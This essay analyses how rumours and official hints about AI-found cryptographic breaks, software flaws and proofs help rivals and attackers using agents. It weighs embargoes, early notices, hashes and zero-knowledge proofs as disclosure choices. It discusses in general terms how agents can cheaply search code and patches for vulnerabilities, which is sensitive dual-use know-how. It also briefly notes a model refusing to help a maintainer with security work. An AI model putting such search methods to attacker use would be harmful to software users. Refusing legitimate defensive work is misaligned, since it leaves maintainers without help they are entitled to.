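Someone who used this rumour to direct agents would probably have done worse than someone who had heard nothing. For example, with invented numbers, a searcher with $3 million to spend on looking for weaknesses in RSA, elliptic curves and lattices might spend $1 million on each without the rumour, but $2.8 million on RSA and $100,000 on each of the others after reading the posts. The search for Anthropic's result would then get $100,000 instead of $1 million.

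A failed search would also have been hard to interpret. After spending $2.8 million on factoring without success, a searcher wouldn't have known whether the rumour was false or the agents weren't good enough. Someone who believed the rumour might well have kept going.

The correct hint was public, but a searcher had no good way to pick it out. The number of people repeating a claim was a bad guide because many of them had heard it from one another. Kobeissi's remark deserved more weight than most, since he said he had seen the result, but it ruled out only one system. OpenAI avoided this problem with the Navier–Stokes rumour by trying every open Millennium problem, but few others had the resources to search that broadly.

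The rumour also misled defenders. On 29 November the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) advised people on Mastodon to check their systems and replace RSA keys with elliptic-curve ones, in case the factoring rumour was true. Lemmer-Webber said this was only a rumour but thought the change was a good idea anyway. Official guidance three days later led many experts to think that the most common elliptic curves were at risk and that RSA was an acceptable stopgap. Anyone who had already switched may have moved from the safer system to the weaker one.

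### What officials confirmed and withheld

On 2 December, the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other government offices said in a joint statement that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They judged that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists eight companies that on the same day supported a faster move to post-quantum methods, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

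At first it wasn't clear whether the agencies just meant Anthropic's lattice papers. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, which are in use now, and was "new" and "valid", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

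Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. NIST's statement did not answer these questions. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement names no affected algorithms and seems to express confidence only in the published lattice work. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

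The advice differed by audience. The NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately, and to find and remove several older methods. Systems that can't yet move can use larger versions of established methods in the meantime, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the dates were not optional. He told the public not to worry about their bank accounts, and said people who use reputable services and automatic updates would get the improvement without doing anything. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

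People were understandably confused, because within a day they heard one agency call for an immediate acceleration and another keep its deadline of 2030. Both agencies can be right, since they advise different users. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he later retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

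### From a warning to a direction hint

The joint statement hinted that a result existed but revealed almost nothing else. The NSA's technical guidance revealed more, and outsiders began to interpret it within hours.

*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), posted the same day, focused on the list of methods that operators should look for. The list includes all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, so it covers P-256 and Curve25519, the 256-bit curves that protect much of the internet. It doesn't include RSA. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the guidance included nothing about progress in building quantum ones.

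There is a good objection to the first inference. According to int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, Kobeissi argued that leaving out P-256 was weak evidence of a new break because the NSA had already dropped it from its approved list a decade earlier. Matishak and Martin likewise note that none of the listed methods were approved for these government systems anyway, and that the guidance doesn't claim anyone has weakened them. Reprinting the old rules would have produced much the same list.

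More evidence arrived the next day. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of being weaker than promised. He didn't know the details. Google's Chrome team announced a plan to stop trusting P-256 keys from the authorities that vouch for websites, starting on 15 March 2027. Schneier's source may have known something or may have read Valsorda's post. Chrome's plan seems harder to dismiss, since Google had endorsed the official guidance and the change makes work for many people. In 2008, David Dagon drew a similar conclusion about Kaminsky's DNS flaw because so many suppliers had patched at once.

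By 5 December, Cook had heard speculation that a new algorithm cuts the strength of an elliptic-curve key, measured in bits, from a half to a third of the key's length, with no change for RSA. A 256-bit key would then provide about 85 bits of security instead of 128. Each bit doubles the work of an attack, so breaking the key would take roughly seven trillion times less work. Cook estimates that breaking a single key would still cost around $100 million, though it could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. That would fit Whitehouse's view that only states need to worry about the threat for now, but someone may have made up the rumoured figure to match the official statements.

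The public hint narrowed from "some cryptography" to a particular family of curves in about a day, and within three days it included a claimed loss of strength. All of this could still be wrong, as the RSA rumour was, but this time people could check the reasoning against an official document.

### Whether to announce that a break exists

Before officials issued a warning, Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told *Nature* that a company with a practical attack should announce that the algorithm exists, withhold the details and give the world time to move to something safer. Kaminsky had asked for the same kind of grace period for DNS once a patch was ready. Cryptography also has a replacement ready, but persuading millions of organisations to install it is slow, and they are unlikely to hurry unless somebody tells them why.

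Delay also does more harm with encryption than with most software. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, and a later upgrade doesn't protect messages that have already been recorded. Suppose an organisation needs its messages to stay secret for ten years and adopts post-quantum encryption in 2030 instead of 2027. Anyone who recorded its traffic during the three-year delay and learned to decrypt it in 2032 could read all of it while it was still sensitive.

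The case against the warning is that it also reaches people who want to find the attack. They learn more from it than from a rumour, because Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery is valid. The investor in the earlier example thought a rumour raised the chance of success from 2% to only about 17%, since it might well have been false. After an official confirmation, the main remaining doubt is whether the investor's own agents are good enough. The joint statement also suggested how to search, since it attributed the discoveries to AI companies and praised their latest models' mathematical abilities.

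Officials could have made the hint less specific by telling everyone only to adopt post-quantum encryption, since that advice is the same whichever older method is weak. But some systems can't make the change for years, and their operators need to know which older methods are still acceptable. The NSA helped them by naming RSA and P-384 as stopgaps, and Valsorda relied largely on this to guess which curves had a problem. The agency probably couldn't have given operators that advice without also revealing the clue.

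Soghoian makes almost the opposite complaint, that officials revealed too little. He argues that without solid information, people panic and rush through upgrades that need years of planning and testing, which can take important systems down. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve for its signatures, was at a two-year low on 3 December, though it had been falling before the warning.

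The case for some warning seems stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw. A maintainer can fix a library quietly and publish the flaw with the patch, as Qualys and others tried to do with Linux, but nobody can quietly replace the encryption of the whole internet. The rumours were also already two weeks old. The argument for a warning would be weaker if the attack were cheap to run, because many more people could then use it. A company could make its warning more believable by demonstrating that it has the attack without revealing how it works.

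### No reported reproduction

As of 5 December, nobody has publicly reported using agents to reproduce the unpublished discoveries, or to find Anthropic's lattice attack from the November rumours before the papers came out. This is weak evidence that the hints were useless. Only three days have passed since the American warning, and OpenAI's agents needed almost four days to solve Navier–Stokes. Someone who succeeded might also have kept quiet to use the attack, to protect users, or because a government asked them to.

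Most of the public discussion was about which systems were unsafe and what users should do, and little of it was about rival searches. The closest argument is in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026). Wang suspects that AI companies found a weakness in 256-bit curves that the NSA already knew about and had kept secret so that it could use it. On this theory, the agency gave up the secret when language models proved able to find the weakness. Wang's main evidence is that the NSA removed P-256 from its approved list in 2015, but the agency could have had other reasons, and Whitehouse called the discovery new. If Wang is right, the companies rediscovered the weakness without needing a rumour about it, although outsiders had long speculated about why the NSA had abandoned the curve.

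The agencies wrote that "companies" had disclosed "discoveries", both in the plural, so two companies may have found the same weakness separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with proofs in October and November, or each may have found a different one. If they found the same one, the NSA probably knows roughly how much time separated the discoveries, which would be useful evidence of how long such a secret can last.

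On 30 November *The Information* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The fields he warned about included factoring, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability, which includes 3-SAT. OpenAI had published a celebrated result on 3-SAT five weeks earlier. int08h, who quotes the report, expects any such pause to be temporary.

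## What the claim implies for disclosure and secrecy

People can use Madhavapeddy's claim to argue for two opposite policies. If a hint is enough for an agent to find a vulnerability, anyone who knows about it should hide even its existence. If other people's agents will find it without a hint, secrecy protects users only briefly, and the maintainers should focus on fixing it quickly. Madhavapeddy asked on Mastodon what open source maintainers are "supposed to do next."

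### When silence helps and when speed does

The choice depends on how likely somebody is to rediscover the vulnerability on any given day, and on how much a hint raises that chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 0.5% a day while outsiders have heard nothing, and 10% a day once news of the vulnerability leaks. Without a leak, the chance of a rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is 1 − 0.995⁹⁰, or about 36%.

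| Daily chance | Within 2 days | Within 7 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no leak) | 1% | 3% | 36% |
| 10% (after a leak) | 19% | 52% | over 99.9% |

After the leak, users face as much risk in a little over four days as they would have faced in 90 days without a leak. A team that expects a hint to raise the risk this much should tell as few people as possible. If the news gets out anyway, the team gains a lot by releasing the patch after two days instead of seven.

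But agents might have a 10% daily chance of finding the vulnerability without any hint. The lower row would then apply even if nobody broke the embargo, and somebody would almost certainly find the vulnerability before the 90 days were over, so hiding its existence would achieve very little and a public warning would do little extra harm.

Some real flaws seem to be rediscovered slowly and others quickly. In the 2017 study of Android, 20% of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, a chance of about 0.25% a day. The online shop flaw that Himanshu Anand reported had eleven finders in six weeks, or about one every four days. A maintainer who has just received a report can't easily tell which of these cases the flaw resembles.

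In the oss-security debate, Bachmeyer (2026) suggested using duplicate reports as a signal to drop the embargo and speed up the repair. In the invented example, a duplicate within two days is about 19 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. After such a duplicate, a maintainer who had thought both rates equally likely would put the probability of the higher one at 95%. Two days without a duplicate would be much less informative, because even at the higher rate there is an 81% chance of seeing none.

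These figures count all rediscoveries, and many second finders are honest people who report the flaw. The figures also exclude the time after the patch is released, when anyone who hasn't installed it is still vulnerable.

### Hiding the existence of a flaw

Louis Nyffenegger (2026), who runs the security training company PentesterLab, argued for silence in July. He compared maintainers to the Allies in the Second World War, who sometimes left decrypted German messages unused to avoid revealing that they had broken the Enigma cipher. He likened announcing a working exploit on social media to Churchill announcing on the radio that the Allies had broken Enigma.

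Nyffenegger gives two examples from that month. Researchers mentioned a flaw in the software library Fastjson, and other people had working exploits before the full details were published. Outsiders also reconstructed a WordPress flaw called wp2shell before its finders published their research. He concludes that "the knowledge that something interesting existed was enough".

These cases are closer to a rumour than the cohttp case is, but the evidence he gives doesn't fully support the conclusion. He doesn't say how much the researchers revealed about Fastjson, or whether the people who reconstructed wp2shell had access to a patch. He also writes that such an announcement gives people a rough idea of where to look, which makes it a direction hint.

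Some maintainers give an existence hint on purpose. On 7 October, Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that a curl release a week later would fix a high-severity flaw. He gave the flaw's CVE number but no details, and had moved the release forward by a few weeks because of it. Curl had published only two flaws of that severity since 2021, so the announcement was much more informative than news of another critical bug in SharePoint.

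The announcement gave administrators a week to prepare for an urgent update. At the invented rates, the risk of rediscovery in that week was 3% if the announcement had no effect and 52% if it raised the daily chance to 10%. Stenberg presumably thought the true risk was closer to 3%.

Once a patch is public, maintainers who want to hide the flaw have to disguise the patch. Nyffenegger recalls that they used to hide security fixes among renamed variables and other irrelevant changes, because a person reading thousands of lines would give up. A model doesn't get tired, so he thinks this no longer works. He suggests misleading readers about the purpose of a change instead, for example by presenting a fix as an optimisation or a routine cleanup. The kernel developer Willy Tarreau already does something milder. In a message that Obenour (2026) quotes, he says he removes unneeded details from the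 descriptions of his changes before releasing the changes.

Disguising a security fix may fool defenders more than attackers. A company that sees an update described as "routine cleanup" has no reason to install it this week, while an attacker's model can ignore the description and read the code. In Kaufman's small test, one of three models identified the Dirty Frag patch as a security fix with certainty from the changed lines alone. Nyffenegger himself doesn't know whether open-source projects can hide fixes without giving up the openness that defines them.

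In April 2026, the calendar company Cal.com made its previously public production code private because AI had made it trivially cheap to scan open code for vulnerabilities, according to Corbridge in *Update #47*. Keeping code private protects an online service better than a program that people install, which attackers can still examine. The change also made it harder for outsiders to help find and fix flaws in Cal.com's code, to which nearly 1,000 people had contributed.

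### Google's early notices

Google's Project Zero team normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a vulnerability. If the patch comes out in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. In July 2025 the team began a trial policy of publicly announcing each report within about a week of sending it to the maker. The notice lists the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires.

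The policy is meant to help companies that build other people's code into their products. The makers of a component often finish a patch long before these companies pass it on to their customers. A company that has seen the notice knows a patch is coming and can ask for it.

An obvious criticism is that the notice also tells attackers where to look. Google replied that, before the deadline, it would not publish technical details or anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw. It accepted that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose code no other company builds on. But by then these vendors received only a minority of its reports, and Google thought a simple rule for everyone justified this drawback.

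Google's reply is weaker now that agents can search a whole program cheaply. A notice about Windows still reveals little, because everybody assumes Windows has undiscovered flaws. But a notice about a small library could save an attacker most of the search, as in the earlier example of 4,000 libraries. Project Zero is also known for finding serious flaws, so an attacker would trust its notices more than gossip.

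Google's trial policy could provide the evidence missing from the experiments. Google could publish a randomly chosen half of its notices after a week and hold back the rest until the patch is ready. The difference in how often other people rediscovered the two groups of flaws would measure the effect of an existence hint. The experiment would expose some users to extra risk, but the current policy already exposes all users to that risk. Comparing reports from before and after July 2025 would be less useful, because agents improved so much over the same period.

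### Madhavapeddy's proposals

Madhavapeddy wants maintainers to develop fixes in private, release them continuously, and have attacks blocked before a patch is available. He also wants small projects to have access to strong models. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) sums up his message as a need for faster patching and release.

Working in private would have kept the cohttp patch from attackers until its release, but fewer people could have checked it. In *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026), Josh Bressers, who hosts a podcast about open-source security, explains that maintainers working in private can't ask the community to review a fix or run their usual automatic tests, because these run on the public code. They also have to remember who knows what about each flaw. Bressers thinks most embargoes leak because somebody forgets a step. With dozens of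 private fixes in progress, there are more steps to forget, and Stanley had seen more accidental leaks for this reason.

Continuous releases would shorten the time between a public fix and a version that users can install. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026), Bressers interviews a researcher who looks for security fixes present in a project's main code but missing from a released version. Bressers says that finding them used to be very hard and is now very easy. Attackers can presumably find them too.

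Google gets fixes to Chrome users quickly by building small updates into the browser. Madhavapeddy points out that the developers of OCaml and Docker can't do the same, because they don't control the computers their software runs on. Asked whether projects might abandon releases and have everyone use the latest development code, Willy Tarreau (2026) replied that this would cause more problems than it solved. A separate stable version lets developers take risks in the development version. Without one, they have to be very careful with every change and often can't make necessary changes that would break existing programs.

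Fast updates also expose users to criminals who hide malicious code in a new release. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes a "cooldown" in which users wait before installing anything new. William Woodruff, who advocates cooldowns, thinks they remove 80–90% of the exposure to such attacks, because security companies and others usually notice the malicious code before the wait ends. But if users wait a week to install a security fix, attackers have that week to study the patch and exploit the flaw it fixes.

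A cooldown rule could exempt releases that fix a known vulnerability, but the exemption would depend on a prompt public record. Nick Craig-Wood reported delays of three to four weeks for CVE numbers. With delays like that, the cooldown would often end before the exemption applied.

Hosting companies can filter out some attacks before they reach a server, which protects users who haven't installed a patch or don't have one yet. Filters work well against flaws like the one in cohttp, because path traversal requests have a recognisable form. They would do nothing against Dirty Frag, because the attacker is already using the computer. The people who write the filter also have to know what to block, so more people learn the secret. An attacker who notices which requests a new filter rejects may also be able to guess the flaw.

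Access to strong models has improved since Claude Fable refused to help Madhavapeddy. Anthropic now scans important open-source projects and sends the maintainers its findings. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl joined in late October and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one message. Anthropic rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. Nine days later, Stenberg wrote that his team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs.

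Stenberg thinks somebody else would probably have found and reported these flaws separately if curl hadn't joined. If so, the scan mainly changed when the reports arrived and what they included. The findings came with ways to reproduce them and, in many cases, suggested patches, which is more than many reporters provide.

A stronger model can still leave a small project with more reports than it can handle. GitHub and Microsoft therefore ran a pilot that sorted the findings first, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). That is about 16 reports per project, and someone still has to fix the problems they describe.

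### Shorter embargoes, or none

Other maintainers now embargo only the worst flaws. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, while high and critical ones stay private (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). The change affects most reports, because over 90% of those in recent years quickly turned out to be below high severity.

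Stenberg made the change because his team was close to exhaustion. He doesn't expect each report to take less work in public, but hopes that more people will share the work. He has also noticed that whenever curl announces flaws and their fixes, an "army" of researchers with AI tools looks for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. If the discussion is public from the start, they can do this before the release instead of after it.

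He admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, which is bad for curl's users. Public handling may also help attackers identify real flaws. In June, Valsorda argued that anyone can now get possible flaws from a model, and that the hard part is working out which ones are real. He thought attackers probably have this problem too. When curl's maintainers publicly confirm five of 45 findings, everyone, including attackers, learns which five are real.

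The damage should be small if the flaws are minor. But maintainers rate flaws one at a time, and attackers sometimes combine several into a serious attack. Stenberg is less worried that people will report a serious flaw in public by mistake, because researchers almost never understate what they have found.

Bressers wants other projects to copy curl. Open-source software is licensed "as is", so in his view volunteers don't owe anyone an urgent fix and can refuse the strain of an embargo. He calls his predictions speculation and accepts that a critical flaw left in public for months might help attackers, but he thinks people too rarely ask what would help the developers. His argument about what volunteers owe is good, but copying curl would make users safer only if the volunteers would otherwise give up.

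That alternative is realistic. libxml2, a library for reading XML, had already adopted a policy against security embargoes. LWN reports that its maintainer once funded his work partly through Google's rewards for bug reports, but came to see no way of earning even a minimal amount. According to a message that Bachmeyer quotes, the developers of three widely used DNS servers also seem to doubt the value of embargoes for flaws that people find with AI.

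A short embargo seems better than none for a serious flaw, even if rediscovery is likely. At the higher invented rate, two days of secrecy still leave an 81% chance that nobody else finds the flaw before the patch is ready. Publishing the report immediately makes more sense when the maintainers need outside help and the fix would otherwise take weeks.

### Proving possession without revealing the content

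People who keep a finding secret can publish a hash of it so that they can prove later that they had it. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text that matches. Someone who publishes a hash today and the text next month can therefore show that they had the text today. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as a scrambled Latin sentence and revealed the solution later.

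When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had found many unpatched flaws, so the company published hashes of documents about some of them and promised to release the documents later. Readers could then check that Anthropic hadn't written the claims after publishing the hashes.

If the hashed text is short, an outsider can guess likely versions and compare their hashes with the published one, so the author should add random characters before hashing. Outsiders also can't check whether the text is correct until it is public. A dishonest person could publish hashes of two notes, one saying that a conjecture is true and the other that it is false, and later reveal only the right one. A complete Lean proof rules out this trick, because nobody can have valid proofs of both claims.

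A zero-knowledge proof goes further and shows that a claim about a secret is true without revealing the secret. A simple example involves a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who can't tell them apart. The friend holds the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether the friend swapped them. If you couldn't tell the balls apart either, you would guess right half the time, and 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

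Mathematicians have built zero-knowledge proofs that a person can publish once for anyone to check. Google used one in 2026, after its researchers designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin. They published the size of computer the attack would need but withheld the design, and the proof showed that they had a design that would run on a computer of that size.

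Both methods still gave outsiders an existence hint. Google's was stronger than a rumour. Like an official confirmation, it left little doubt that the design existed. Google also told rivals how large a design to aim for. Disclosing this much was probably acceptable because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run the attack, and Bitcoin owners need years to prepare.

Someone who only wants to establish priority can publish a hash without saying what it is for. OpenAI and Anthropic both date their disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to 16 October, but outsiders can't verify either date. If each had published an unexplained hash that day, both could now prove the date without having told the other anything useful. An unexplained hash wouldn't work as a warning, since users can't prepare for a danger nobody has described.

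### Publishing a proof before somebody else does

In mathematics, secrecy protects authors' credit for a proof and gives them time to write it up. Buckmaster told OpenAI in an email on 3 September that he and Alpöge had decided not to rush out a Lean file with an unpolished paper, because he wanted readers to read a normal mathematical argument first. Four days later the pair gave up this plan and published in a hurry.

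The calculation for embargoes applies here too. If the pair needed three more weeks, the chance of someone else finishing first would be 10% at the lower invented rate and 89% at the higher one. An author who believes the higher rate has to publish a rough version, which other mathematicians then have to make readable.

A reader of Peter Woit's blog concluded that people will now need to be as secretive as Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for years and told only a few people. Such secrecy is hard to keep in a collaboration, especially when one member works for an AI company. It also prevents others who are trying to prove the same thing from building on the work.

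The pair could instead have published as soon as Lean accepted their Euler proof on 22 August, and explained it later. That would have been ten days before OpenAI heard the rumour, so they would clearly have been first, and nobody would have thought they had solved a Millennium problem. But OpenAI's agents could then have built on their proof, and might have beaten the pair to Navier–Stokes even sooner.

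According to Buckmaster, one of OpenAI's offers was that the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. This resembles coordinated disclosure and could work well between groups that trust each other, but Buckmaster didn't trust OpenAI and declined.

The question of credit also extends to work done before the final proof. Buckmaster wrote that the basic ideas belonged to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. A commenter on Woit's blog thought Buckmaster should have worked with them "instead of outgunning them". The Spanish mathematicians' open papers helped the pair and, very probably, OpenAI's agents. If agents can quickly finish other people's work, giving all the credit to whoever finishes would discourage people from publishing promising but incomplete methods.

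### An account of how the proof was made

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Woit (2026), a mathematician at Columbia University, asked mathematicians in *A Modest Proposal* to adopt a rule from experimental science. Under the rule, anyone who uses AI agents to prove something should also publish a detailed account of how they did it, including the agents, the training data, the prompts and when they sent them. Woit argued that others could then learn the method, disputes about priority would be easier to settle, and journals could treat a proof that came from the prompt "solve problem X" differently from one that depended on human insight.

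Some readers objected that this asks more of AI than of people. They argued that nobody requires mathematicians to explain how they got an idea, and that a proof a computer can check is already more reproducible than most research. Woit replied that he wasn't concerned with reproducibility, and that the community needs to understand what the new tools are doing. His reply seems right on the question of hints, since readers can't tell from a valid proof whether a rumour prompted it.

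In practice, as another reader pointed out, nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can repeat a search without access to the model. A record of prompts would also leave out a remark that a colleague made over lunch. Peter Shor, best known for the quantum method of factoring numbers, recalled a case from before AI in which someone mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university, who soon posted a similar result. The first person couldn't do much about it.

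A company could also edit its records before publishing them. It would help to publish a hash of its prompts every day during a search, because the company could then keep the prompts private until the end and still show that it hadn't changed them.

Companies may not want to publish accounts of how a proof was made. One commenter believed that OpenAI keeps its prompts private so that its model appears to need no human guidance. Another noted that Alpöge hadn't released the prompts behind several of his own earlier results with Claude. A third thought mathematicians have no leverage, since a boycott by every academic would barely affect the companies' income. Journals and prize committees have a little more leverage, because they can refuse to recognise a proof without such an account.

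A group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing such results supports publishing these details. In a statement that Woit quotes, it also asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, saying "we do not endorse this practice". Had OpenAI followed this advice, the rumour couldn't have led to a search with the new model, and Buckmaster and Alpöge would have been competing only against people with tools like their own. The proof would also have come later. A few months' delay matters little for a theorem with no urgent use, but companies that treat famous problems as advertisements for new models are unlikely to agree.

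### Unpublished work typed into a model

A dispute similar to the one over the pair's Codex drafts has arisen in software. According to Stanley, maintainers were using public models to write fixes for flaws under embargo, and many relied on the models so much that they resisted being told to stop.

Some business contracts promise that the company won't train on a customer's text, or that nothing will pass from one customer to another. Stanley wasn't sure whether to believe such promises or whether the companies are competent enough to keep them. Even a reliable promise protects only customers with that type of account, so a volunteer or doctoral student with a personal subscription may have to find the right setting.

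AI companies could leave unpublished proofs and security work out of training unless the author agrees, but such work is hard to recognise when it arrives as ordinary conversation. A delay might be easier to apply. If a company waited a year before training on any conversation, most embargoes would have ended and many papers would be public. The company would lose some fresh data, but its customers would have less reason to keep their best work away from its products. Without such limits, the safest course for researchers is to use a model that runs on their own computer, which is usually weaker.

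### Sharing early or waiting

Whether to share unfinished work openly depends a good deal on who can use it. Open sharing lets people combine partial results and prevents the kind of wasted effort that Wiener described during the war. It also stops false rumours, since nobody needs to guess what a group has done. Bressers and Stenberg similarly argue that more people can help repair a software flaw if they can see it.

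However, publishing a partial result shows others which direction to pursue, and this most helps whoever has the most agents. A mathematician who shares a promising idea may help a few colleagues, but a company with 10,000 agents can finish the work within days. Similarly, a public bug report helps an attacker most if the attacker can exploit the bug faster than volunteers can fix it.

Saying nothing until release protects the finder only while the work is actually secret. A vague announcement is often the worst choice, because it gives rivals or attackers a reason to search without giving colleagues or users anything they can use. An early announcement should include something its audience can act on, such as the date of an update or the name of a safer method. Until they can offer that, finders are usually better off staying silent and finishing the work quickly.
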